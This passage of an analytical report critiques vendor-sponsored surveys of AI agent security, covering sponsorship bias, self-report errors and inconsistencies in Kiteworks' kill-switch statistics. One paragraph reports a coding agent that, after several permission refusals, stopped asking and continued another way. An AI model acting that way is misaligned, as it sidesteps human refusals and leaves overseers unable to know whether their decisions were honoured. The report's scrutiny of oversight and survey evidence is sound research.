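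One of Baron's conclusions also fits the sponsor's interests better than the data. She writes that teams are using governance as a stopgap because they lack identity controls, which Aembit sells. But the two most common ways of containing an agent, each reported by 49%, were disabling its identity and revoking its session tokens (temporary proofs of login), which are both identity controls.

### A summary that contradicts its own survey

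The clearest distortion is in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), published by NeuralTrust, which sells security software for agents. Its summary says that 72% of organisations have deployed or are scaling agents but only 29% have comprehensive security controls, and concludes that adoption has outpaced defence. In the responses to the survey's adoption question, however, only 10% had fully deployed agents in production and another 4% were scaling them across departments, while 40% were running pilots and 46% had not started.

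By those answers, comprehensive controls were about twice as common as deployed agents (29% against 14%). Adoption was only 54% with pilots included.

NeuralTrust may just have been careless. The summary also says that 65% of organisations monitor their agents' activity, but the figure from the survey question is 42%. That error doesn't help a security vendor, because it makes companies look better protected.

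### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have studied sponsorship much more thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

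The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Good methods therefore didn't remove the difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

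A later review by Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, found a much larger gap in nutrition research. They classified the conclusions of 500 studies on meat and health before checking who had funded them. Of the studies with meat-industry funding, 75% reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 10% of independently funded ones. Sponsors may have chosen questions or researchers likely to help them, so this doesn't prove that they altered anyone's findings. Companies may likewise pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. This could partly explain why *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

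The direction of these effects probably carries over to agent surveys, but their size does not. A clinical trial usually compares a product with an alternative, often under a plan written in advance. A vendor's survey has no such comparison and seldom has a public plan, so the sponsor has more freedom to shape the results. Nobody appears to have compared sponsored and independent agent surveys that asked the same questions, and there may be too few independent ones to do so. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar shortage in cybersecurity, where vendors sponsor much of the research on whether information about attackers is worth buying.

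Election polling is a closer parallel, because campaigns commission polls and decide which ones to release. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* estimates that the polls presidential campaigns publish favour their own candidate by about 3 points on average. Campaigns tend to release the favourable results, though they rarely invent numbers. Analysts can correct for this bias because each election shows how far off the polls were.

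A sponsor's poll can mislead badly when there are no independent polls to compare it with. The Washington Monthly (2026) describes an August primary that no independent pollster surveyed. Two days before the vote, someone leaked two of the Keohokalole campaign's polls, the first showing the candidate 8 points behind and the second 7 points ahead. Traders on a prediction market raised Keohokalole's chance of winning to 70%, but the candidate lost by 21 points. Vendors' surveys of agent security can't be checked against anything like an election result, so nobody can calculate how much to correct them.

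### What the sponsors disclose

Readers could judge a sponsor's choices better if they could see them. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists what researchers should disclose. When they release results, they should give the exact questions, explain how they found respondents, and describe any weighting (adjusting the answers to match the population) or state that there was none. Within 30 days of a request, they should also provide the number of people behind each subgroup result and the information needed to calculate a response or participation rate.

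The table scores nine agent and AI security surveys published in 2026 on five of these items. It covers the release, web page or report in which each sponsor presents its results or methods, because AAPOR wants readers to be able to find the main items without searching several sources. A full report elsewhere may disclose more. "Partly" means the sponsor gives some of the information.

| Survey | Respondents | Questionnaire | Sample source | Response rate | Weighting | Exact bases |
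|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, by AlphaSights | 150 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Okta, by Apprize360 | 784 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 | No | No | No | No | No |
| NeuralTrust | 164 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
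| Gravitee | 750 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Darktrace | 1,540 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Salt Security, first half of 2026 | 327 | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Disclosed in full** | | **0 of 9** | **0 of 9** | **0 of 9** | **0 of 9** | **0 of 9** |
| **Disclosed in part** | | **2 of 9** | **1 of 9** | **0 of 9** | **0 of 9** | **2 of 9** |

Seven of the nine disclose none of the five items. All nine name the sponsor and give the number of respondents, and all but Salt Security give the month or months of the survey. Omitting response rates and bases doesn't breach the code unless someone has asked for them. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code, although AAPOR expects every survey researcher to follow it.

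Okta prints many of the questions in its Apprize360 survey and says that Apprize360 recruited a panel, but doesn't say where the panel came from. NeuralTrust prints ten of its 12 questions, each with a base of 164. One of those bases must be wrong, because NeuralTrust says 164 people reported which types of incident they had suffered, but only 19.5% of respondents, or about 32 people, had suffered any.

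As with Deloitte's 21%, Token Security doesn't state which respondents one of its percentages covers. In its survey, 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent, and 61% reported data exposure "as a result". If the 61% is a share of those with incidents, about 40% of all organisations surveyed had data exposed. If it is a share of all respondents, nearly all the organisations with incidents had data exposed.

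AAPOR's members also promise to correct factual distortions of their data, including distortions by sponsors. Under that rule, the Cloud Security Alliance would have had good reason to correct the "9 in 10" claim by Zenity's chief executive instead of printing it in a press release.

### The case for sponsored surveys

Most of these surveys would not exist without sponsors. Few academics have the money or contacts to question hundreds of security specialists, but vendors do. In Okta's Apprize360 survey, for example, 91% of the executives led or oversaw teams responsible for AI. Vendors' knowledge of the technology can also improve a questionnaire.

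Some sponsors also publish caveats and inconvenient results. In its release for Strata, the Alliance concedes that respondents seemed confused about what counts as an autonomous agent. VentureBeat explains that its June survey was a single wave and cannot show month-to-month trends. The Token Security release includes, well below the headline, the finding that 66% of organisations had clear guardrails for their agents.

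Every vendor in the table has a commercial interest in its results, which is a reason to check them but doesn't prove them wrong. There is also evidence of distortion, because the claims published by Okta, Strata, Zenity and NeuralTrust overstate the answers they report, as does the headline on the Aembit survey. None of this suggests that anyone falsified answers. Whether sponsors also dropped awkward questions or withheld dull results is unknown, because they don't publish the full questionnaires with all the answers. Distorted claims are easier to correct when the sponsor prints the underlying figures. For example, readers can replace Okta's 98% with the 17% who called agent controls a significant requirement.

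## Do people describe their own organisation's controls accurately?

The figures behind a sponsor's headline show what respondents answered, but those answers may be wrong. Self-report inflation is how far people's accounts of their own controls exceed what an independent check finds. Independent checks of whole organisations measure it most directly, while studies of individuals better show how it arises.

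### Four causes of a wrong answer

The retailer's operations manager answers "yes" to a survey question about whether her company reviews unusual refunds, although nobody has looked at one for six weeks.

A manager who answers a survey may not know that her company's reviews have stopped, for example because the employee who did them has left and nobody told her. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues compared interviews, survey answers and computer logs from 37 Windows 7 users and found that 28 misunderstood what was happening on their own computers. A manager who answers for a whole company has to describe many systems that she has never used. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

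A respondent may want to look competent. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and it can affect anonymous answers too. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a survey of 505 senior executives, reports that 72% of them fear being judged if AI experiments fail. They presumably fear their colleagues' judgement more than a survey firm's, but people who are used to defending a project at work may also defend it in a questionnaire.

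A respondent may treat a policy as if staff followed it, for example by reporting that weekly reviews happen because the company handbook requires them. In the HFS survey, 53% named a human in the loop as their main way of governing AI, but only 18% could question the reasoning behind what they approved. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least 35% relied mainly on human approval but couldn't question the reasoning. Some of their approvals may still work, since a supervisor can check a photograph of a broken kettle without knowing how the agent reasoned. IBM seems to consider the confusion between policy and practice common, since it advises technology leaders to "stop treating policy documents as if they're active controls".

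Finally, she may let a general impression influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. The refund agent has cut waiting times and customers like it, so she assumes that its logs, limits and reviews are in good order. Unlike ignorance about reviews, which would distort one answer, a favourable impression raises them all, and they then look more trustworthy because they agree.

A "don't know" option would help a manager who realises that she doesn't know. It would do nothing for one who believes the handbook.

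### When people understate their controls

Errors can also make controls look worse than they are. The IT department may have capped the agent's payments without telling the manager, who then reports that no cap exists. A specialist may apply a stricter standard than the survey's designers intended. A security engineer who knows about the queued payments might answer that the company can't stop its refund agent, while the manager, who knows only about the button, answers that it can.

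*Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019) found a similar pattern when it compared questionnaires with monitoring of people's phones and network traffic. Participants with poor security awareness answered more firmly than those with good awareness, and reported safer behaviour than the monitoring recorded. If companies behave the same way, a careless one could outscore a careful one in a survey, and subtracting a fixed amount from every company's score would not correct this.

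### Comparing security answers with records

*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (Wash, Rader and Fennell, 2017) compared survey answers from 122 people with records of their computer use over six weeks. For most of the behaviours measured, people's answers had no detectable correlation with what they did. The exceptions were mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action. *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild* (2021) summarises the result as showing that people answer questions about awareness less accurately than questions about actions.

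Survey answers can correlate clearly with the truth and still be inaccurate. If every retailer said it could stop an agent in half the time it really takes, the claims would correlate perfectly with the real times but would all be too low.

The participants in that study were everyday computer users, and professionals might do better. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) tested people who work in IT by showing them certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. Fifty-five participants said their trust in a certificate depended on how long ago it had expired, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate. The other 19 may have found this information elsewhere, or described how they thought a professional should decide. In an experiment in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), people's stated security intentions and internet skills were unrelated to whether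 they turned on two-factor login.

*Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the largest comparison, gives a somewhat more favourable picture of surveys. It compared 517,932 records of software updates on home computers with 2,092 survey responses. Each respondent saw one of 11 real update messages, for programs such as Firefox and Adobe Flash, and said how soon they would install the update or how soon a friend should. People advising a friend recommended installing it immediately, while people answering for themselves said they would do it within a week. According to the records, most users took a few weeks.

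The survey respondents did not own the monitored computers, so the study cannot show that any individual misreported. The records also left out computers that never installed the update, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

Redmiles and colleagues found that the survey answers mostly differed from the records in a consistent direction, so surveys could still be useful for identifying which factors matter. For example, people who had updated promptly in the past were more likely to do so again in both, but the effect was medium-sized in the survey and small in the records. The differences were not consistent for details that respondents had to read closely, such as whether the message mentioned a restart.

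None of these studies involved managers describing a company. Managers have some advantages, including audit reports and staff they can ask. But people in the studies reported their own regular actions most accurately, and agent controls are mostly software settings or other people's work. The retailer's manager could probably say accurately how often she opens the dashboard, but she might never notice whether the agent's payment key expires on schedule.

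### METR's developers

People can misjudge even work they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

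Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they still estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The developers had first-hand knowledge, which many managers lack, but they had to make a difficult comparison between what happened and what would have happened without AI. A manager who says whether a log exists doesn't need to imagine an alternative. The trial is therefore a better guide to how accurately people answer questions such as "Have your controls reduced incidents?" than questions such as "Do you keep a log?"

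The slowdown finding is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (confidence interval 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. Their optimism may have become more accurate as the tools improved, so the original gap of 39 points is not suitable as a standard correction for surveys about AI.

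METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times the speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR reviewed seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of those people and concluded that both had overstated the change.

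METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, but acknowledges they may have overcorrected or do different work. Similarly, a security specialist who has watched a shutdown drill fail might describe a company's controls more gloomily than a colleague who has never seen one. Without a record to compare the answers with, we can't tell from a survey whether the specialist is being realistic or too harsh.

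METR expects managers and productivity researchers to give more grounded answers than individual workers, so it recommends questioning them instead in future surveys of this kind. This is a reasonable argument for asking managers about the value of employees' work, which they routinely compare, but a weaker one for asking them about a payment queue they never see.

### How developers supervise agents

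Software developers were among the first people to work with agents every day, and two studies from 2026 describe how developers supervise them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions and oversight. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

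Respondents could choose several answers. The percentages correspond to 74 and 43 people, so at least ten people chose both. Those two answers can be consistent, because a developer might watch closely while an agent edits payment software but leave it alone while it writes routine tests. In the survey, 70.1% said that they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. A manager who has to summarise this behaviour with "yes" or "no" could reasonably give either answer.

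The 69.2% also depends on people noticing when an interruption is necessary. Salerno and colleagues found that 73.0% of their 115 survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. In the same survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were really taking the actions they reported, so at least 41 respondents expressed both full understanding and this doubt. Perhaps they meant that they understood the finished code, which they could inspect, but not everything the agent did to produce it.

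Answers about attention show a similar gap. Of the 107 respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore said the first without saying the second. Some may check only the file name or the command, which can be sensible. Logged approvals could show how long each person spent on a request, but Salerno and colleagues had only people's own accounts.

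One interviewee, a developer, refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued in another way, and the developer could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. The developer could truthfully report having a human in the loop without knowing whether the refusals had prevented anything.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. A survey that asks only about approval or monitoring would miss the developers who supervise mostly before the agent starts.

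The same developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But a test covers only what the person writing it thought of. At the retailer, a developer could test that the agent never refunds more than £200 at once and tell the manager that the limit works, although the agent can still refund £150 twice. The manager would then honestly give a wrong answer in a survey.

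Twelve of the 17 developers in the interview study worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for developers in general, but both studies show how much variety a single answer about "oversight" can hide.

### Why confident firms report incidents

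AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) describes a "confidence-incident paradox" in an Osterman Research survey of 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. More than four in five were very or extremely confident that their organisation could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" had experienced at least one AI-related incident of unauthorised access in the past year.

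An organisation can report an incident and still be confident in its controls. The incidents happened during the previous year, while the confidence may concern the controls in place now. A retailer that fixed the cause of a March leak in April could reasonably be confident in May. In the same survey, 95.5% of organisations had taken some action over their security concerns about agents, most often adding human-in-the-loop controls. Respondents may also have understood "prevent" to mean "nearly always prevent". A company that blocks 9,999 of 10,000 attempts has still had an incident, and it may know about that one because it monitors access well.

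AvePoint's own figures weigh against its suggestion that confidence may be a sign of risk rather than protection. The incident rate was 10 points lower among "extremely confident" respondents than among "very confident" ones. With about 240 and 380 respondents in those groups, the margin of error on the difference would be just under 8 points if the sample were random, so chance alone would not easily explain the gap. To show that confidence signals risk, AvePoint would need a lower incident rate among unconfident respondents. It gives no rate for them, so confident firms could be either more or less safe than unconfident ones.

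AvePoint also attributes respondents' high confidence to policies and planned controls rather than working controls. This is plausible, but AvePoint offers no survey result to support it. Some respondents probably were overconfident, since 62% is a high rate for people who reported the highest confidence. A better test would record each firm's confidence first and then count its incidents over the following year.

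### One person supplies the cause and the effect

In the press release for its survey, IBM (2026) reports that organisations which build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and 18% higher operating margins. The text of the full report includes the margin figure but not the incident figure.

One reason for caution is common-method bias, a false or exaggerated association that can arise when researchers measure two things in the same way, often by asking one person about both. In IBM's survey, executives described their organisation's controls and also reported its incidents. IBM's report refers to associations in "survey and modeled data", which suggests that the executives supplied the margins too. An executive who thinks everything is going well may describe stronger controls, remember fewer incidents and round the margin up.

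A made-up survey of 200 retailers shows how this could create a link out of nothing. In reality, their controls have no effect on incidents. Half of the managers are cheerful, and 80% of them report strong controls. Separately, 80% of them report few incidents. The other half are gloomy, and both figures are 40%. The survey would produce these results:

| Reported controls | Cheerful managers | Gloomy managers | Total | Total reporting few incidents |
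|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 40 | 120 | 80 (67%) |
| Weak | 20 | 60 | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Retailers with strong controls would appear 17 percentage points more likely to have few incidents, purely because of their managers' moods, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

IBM's statistical method does not remove the problem. IBM used structural equation modelling, which infers a hidden quantity from several observed ones, to estimate governance maturity from seven features, including access controls, override mechanisms and rollback procedures. The resulting score reflects whatever makes the seven answers rise and fall together, which could be a well-run programme or the general outlook of the executive who gave all seven.

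The bias is unlikely to affect every figure equally. An executive probably knows the company's operating margin fairly well, so mood should distort the reported margin less than a judgement about governance. Confounding may matter more for margins. Profitable companies can afford better controls, and companies in some industries may have both high margins and strict regulators.

Incident counts are more vulnerable to error, because many of the executives who supplied them also said that their IT departments could not keep track of new technology. IBM also counts only unintended or harmful events that "required human correction". If the retailer's payment system automatically blocks a £400 refund, the event doesn't count because no human has to correct anything, but it may count if a supervisor catches the refund. Organisations with automated controls could therefore report fewer incidents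 even if their agents made just as many mistakes.

The 25% figure is also hard to interpret because IBM does not specify whether it means incidents in total or per agent. IBM reports that organisations with built-in control run 16 times as many agents. If they have 25% fewer incidents in total, they have about one twenty-first as many per agent, which would be a very large improvement. If they have 25% fewer incidents per agent, they have 12 times as many in total.

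IBM warns at the end of its full report that the relationships "should not be interpreted as proof of direct causality". The press release omits that warning and says that organisations which design control into their AI systems "achieve significantly stronger performance outcomes". Built-in control may well reduce incidents, but to measure the effect, IBM would need incident records that don't depend on the memory of the person describing the controls.

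## How does one widely quoted survey hold up when checked line by line?

The claim that 60% of organisations cannot terminate a misbehaving AI agent comes from Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging and controlling sensitive data. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) used a survey of 225 leaders in security, IT, compliance and risk from the last quarter of 2025. The company surveyed another 459 people in the second quarter of 2026 for its annual report, *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). Both reports give enough detail to check many of the numbers against one another, and quite a few don't match.

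### From "no kill switch" to "cannot terminate"

In the 2025 survey, 40% of organisations had a kill switch for AI and 60% did not. Kiteworks restated the 60% as organisations that "can't quickly terminate" a misbehaving agent, then dropped "quickly" in its closing pages. But an organisation without a kill switch may still be able to stop an agent. If the retailer's IT department can cancel the refund agent's payment key in two minutes, but nobody there calls this a kill switch, the retailer could be counted in the 60%.

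Some of the 60% counted as unable to terminate an agent may not have had one. Every organisation in the survey had agentic AI on its roadmap, but a retailer that only planned to launch a refund agent the following year could meet that description. Only 33% had or planned autonomous workflow agents, which act without approval for each step. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% lacked a kill switch, compared with 46% of technology companies.

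The claim changed further as other writers repeated it. Kiteworks' security chief, writing in TechInformed, kept the word "quickly", as did Forkast, but TechRepublic's *‘Agents of Chaos’* left it out. The Nexus Guard's headline, *63% of Organizations Cannot Stop Their Own AI Agents*, was based on a different result, the share of organisations that could not restrict agents to authorised purposes. Organisations without such restrictions may still be able to stop their agents.

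### A definition published seven months later

In the annual report, Kiteworks defines a kill switch as a "formal documented capability to terminate AI agent operations on demand". It adds that an organisation may have automatic session timeouts without a formal kill switch, or a documented kill switch without tested automation.

This definition covers few of the seven conditions for stopping an agent in practice. The retailer that can cancel a payment key but has never written the procedure down would count as lacking a kill switch, while one with a six-page procedure that nobody has tried could count as having one.

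Kiteworks' definition of a kill switch treats automation as a separate matter, but elsewhere in the annual report it describes organisations without a kill switch as having "no automated mechanism" to terminate an agent. The 2025 report doesn't define the term, so readers can't tell what the original 60% lacked.

### Three figures for one control

The annual report gives the share of organisations with a kill switch as 30% in its summary table and again beside the definition. In the main findings the share is 21%, from which Kiteworks concludes that 79% have none. A chart of seven AI controls implies 35% by elimination, because its other six values match, to within a point, the figures given elsewhere for the other six controls.

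The same result could appear as two percentages if one was calculated from all respondents and the other only from those whose organisations had deployed AI. Since 64% of respondents' organisations had deployed AI, the first percentage might be 0.64 times the second. No two of the three percentages have that ratio, although 21% and 35% come close, with a ratio of 0.6.

Alternatively, the 21% may belong to another question. Kiteworks' list of AI governance capabilities includes a kill switch and, separately, a single control point for revoking agents' access across all systems. A later Kiteworks blog post, *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026), gives 21% as the share with "a single control point". A retailer that had to stop its refund agent and its voucher agent from separate dashboards would lack a single control point, even if each agent had a working kill switch.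 If this explanation is right, the 79% is not the share of organisations without a kill switch.

Another post, Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026), describes the 79% as organisations that lack a *tested* kill switch. Nothing in the annual report supports this, because its figure measures only whether organisations have a kill switch.

Kiteworks discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that AI can introduce errors. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so here. Either way, a careful editor should have noticed three different values for the control the company was publicising most.

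### Changing the base

An organisation that has not deployed AI has little use for a kill switch, though it may have written a procedure in advance. If every organisation with a kill switch had also deployed AI, the share among AI users would be

30% ÷ 0.64 ≈ 47%

The table applies the same assumption to all three figures.

| Published share with a kill switch | Without one, all 459 respondents | With one, AI users only | Without one, AI users only |
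|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 79% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 70% | 47% | 53% |
| 35% | 65% | 55% | 45% |

A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report that nearly four in five organisations lack a kill switch, or that most organisations using AI have one. The organisations using AI include some that use outside AI platforms but may not run agents, so the share with a kill switch could be higher still among organisations that run agents.

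A change of base also made the two surveys appear to match. In 2025, 54% of boards did not have AI governance among their top five topics. In the annual report, Kiteworks says 54% still have no standing agenda item on AI data governance, and that this confirms the earlier figure "precisely". But the new figure covers only AI users. Among all respondents, 70% had no such item, so Kiteworks could have reported a 16-point deterioration instead. Neither comparison would mean much, because the surveys asked about different things.

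The incident figures have a similar problem. The annual report highlights a finding that 80% of organisations had an AI-related security incident. Elsewhere, Kiteworks gives 80% as the share with a security incident of any kind, and 64% as the share of AI users with an AI incident, which works out at 41% of all respondents. Yet in a chart of AI incidents, only 22% chose "none of the above", which suggests that 78% had one. At least one of these figures must be wrong or be a percentage of an unstated group.

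### More organisations forward logs than generate them

According to the annual report, 33% of organisations send a central log platform records of what their AI systems accessed, but only 29% generate such records. Kiteworks itself calls the two figures "logically inconsistent". It suggests that some respondents described a policy or intention rather than what their systems did, and advises readers to treat both numbers as upper limits.

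The question's format may be a simpler explanation. Respondents could choose several answers from a list that included both options, so someone who ticked "forwarded" may have thought it already implied "generated". In that case, 29% is too low. From the same list, 37% chose real-time alerts for unusual data access by AI, which also require some record of that access.

The percentages alone don't establish Kiteworks' conclusion that, whichever figure is more accurate, most organisations can neither generate nor forward these logs. If nobody ticked both options, 62% of organisations would have at least one of the two capabilities. The conclusion holds only if more than 12% of respondents ticked both, and Kiteworks doesn't publish the overlap.

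### Self-reported or not?

Kiteworks states early in its annual report that "all findings are self-reported", but two pages later it says that its maturity scores do not come from "self-reported estimates". Its press release, *AI Readiness Score of 16 Out of 100* (2026), goes further, claiming that the scores cannot be "inflated by perception". In *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps*, the trade site SecurityInfoWatch quotes a company executive describing the data as "grounded in deployed controls, not stated intentions".

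The idea behind these claims is reasonable. Asking whether a company has a particular control is more specific than asking how confident its managers feel, and probably produces less optimistic answers. But each answer is still one person's unchecked account.

The survey's results show how limited a respondent's knowledge can be. Without the chance to consult a colleague, 49% of respondents could not identify their organisation's log management platform, and 41% could not identify the standard against which auditors assess it. Kiteworks argues that people who know so little would overrate their organisation's maturity, and that its scores avoid this by counting controls, but it relied on the same people to report which controls existed.

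The 49% who could not name the platform must include IT and security leaders, not just lawyers and compliance managers. About 74% of the sample held IT or security jobs, so even if all of the other 26% failed the question, at least 23% of the sample (49 minus 26) were IT or security leaders who also failed it, or nearly a third of the respondents in those jobs.

Someone may know whether their company can stop an agent even if they have forgotten the product's name. But Kiteworks scores every control as either deployed or not deployed, so it presumably counts a respondent who didn't know whether their company had a kill switch as not having one.

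### What one answer does to the score

Kiteworks publishes the formulas for its three scores. The Data Security Maturity Score is the percentage of 11 security controls that an organisation has deployed, and the AI Governance Maturity Score is the percentage of 19 AI governance capabilities. The averages were 39 and 35. The third score combines them:

readiness index = security score × governance score / 100

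Multiplying the two averages gives 13.7, but the published average is 16.2. Kiteworks correctly explains that organisations that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, which raises the average of the products.

Part of that relationship is built into the scores. The kill switch counts towards both, as do log forwarding, board reporting, controls on AI vendors and software that blocks sensitive data from reaching AI tools. An organisation with average scores of 39 and 35 has an index of 13.7. If its manager says that it also has a kill switch, the scores rise to 48.1 and 40.3, and the index to

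48.1 × 40.3 / 100 ≈ 19.4

One mistaken "yes" would therefore raise the index by about 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that perception can't inflate the scores.

The formulas also contradict the main advice in the report's opening letter. Kiteworks argues that money spent on AI governance improves readiness more than the same money spent on general security. It compares two changes. Raising the governance score from 35 to 60 adds about 10 points to the index. Kiteworks says "adding four security controls" would raise the security score from 39 to 55 and add fewer than 6 points.

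But each security control is worth 9.1 points, so that 16-point rise represents fewer than two controls, not four. Adding four controls would raise the security score by 36 points and the index by nearly 13. That is more than the gain from raising the governance score to 60, which would take about five new capabilities. At the average scores, a typical security control adds 3.2 points to the index and a typical governance capability adds 2.1, so the formula supports the opposite advice. Kiteworks also publishes no costs, which it would need to support any claim about spending.

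Kiteworks repeated the mistaken comparison in its press release. The company sells AI governance tools, so a commercial motive is possible, but it also sells general data security, so an arithmetic error is at least as likely.

### Did human review fall from 59% to 30%?

In the 2025 survey, 59% of organisations had a human in the loop. In the annual survey, about six months later, 30% reported human-in-the-loop review. If both samples were random, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from sampling chance alone) would be

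√(0.59 × 0.41 / 225 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 459) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. The 29-point fall is more than seven times as large. When nothing has changed, chance produces a difference of two standard errors only about one time in 20, and a difference of seven practically never. But as with the fall in human review that JumpCloud reported, the survey may have changed rather than the organisations.

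The wording on human oversight became narrower. The 2025 report lists "human-in-the-loop" without explaining the term. The annual report describes it in one place as review of "high-risk AI actions" and in another as review before AI systems access "high-risk data". If the retailer's supervisor approves large refunds but the agent reads customer records freely, the retailer has a human in the loop under the first two descriptions but not the third.

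The base also changed, as only 4% of the 2025 respondents reported no AI use, but 36% of the 2026 respondents had not deployed AI. If only organisations with AI had human review, the rates among them would be about 61% in the first survey and 47% in the second. The change in base would then account for about half of the fall. The remaining gap of roughly 15 points is more than three standard errors, so it needs another explanation, such as the new wording or a real decline.

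Geography probably explains less. The 2025 survey covered eight regions, including Australia, which did better than average on nearly every measure, while the annual sample was at least half European. But European Business Magazine's *Europe’s AI Security Controls Lag Global Standards, New Research Finds* reports that in the 2025 survey between 32% and 37% of French, German and British organisations had AI anomaly detection, compared with 40% worldwide. If Europe trailed by a similar amount on human review, a more European sample would lower the result by only a few percentage points.

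For kill switches, the size of the change depends on which 2026 figure is used. A fall from 40% in 2025 to 35% is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. A fall to 30% is 2.6 standard errors, and a fall to 21% is 5. Kiteworks uses the 30% in one comparison with the 2025 survey and the 21% in another.

Kiteworks's blog post also describes the earlier result incorrectly. In late 2025, 60% of organisations had no kill switch, and Kiteworks projected that between 26% and 36% would lack one at the end of 2026. The post says Kiteworks had projected that 60% would still lack a tested kill switch by the time of the annual survey. The real projection would have made the new result look even worse, which suggests carelessness rather than spin.

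The trend in audit trails is more suspicious. In 2025, 33% of organisations *lacked* "evidence-quality" audit trails, and in 2026 only 33% *had* "tamper-evident" ones. Kiteworks says the share without them rose from 33% to 67%. If the terms mean the same thing, about half of the organisations that had audit trails lost them within six months. The new term may be stricter, or somebody may have reversed the figure.

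### Mistakes that readers can repair

Most of these checks are possible only because Kiteworks publishes so much detail. The annual report lists the items in each score, the formulas, the respondents' jobs and the number of organisations at each level of maturity. Kiteworks also warns that only three respondents were defence contractors, although the report still devotes a boxed feature to them. A company that released only a few headline percentages would have looked more consistent, because readers could have checked less.

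Kiteworks published enough detail for readers to resolve some contradictions. Europe and the UK make up 50% of the sample (231 respondents) on one page and 56% (258) on others. The difference of 27 equals the number of respondents from "other" regions, so Kiteworks must have added them to the Europe and UK group in the higher figure.

Kiteworks also gives two sets of regional figures for "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of unapproved AI tools. In one passage, the share of organisations that discovered it is 57% in North America, 59% in the Middle East and 34% in Europe. In another, the shares are 73%, 76% and 57%. Weighted by region, the first set averages 44%, which is the share of all respondents who discovered shadow AI at least quarterly. The second averages about 64%, close to the 65% who discovered it at all. Both sets therefore seem to be correct, but with different definitions.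 However, Kiteworks claims that Middle Eastern organisations discover the least shadow AI because their detection is poor, when they discover the most in both sets.

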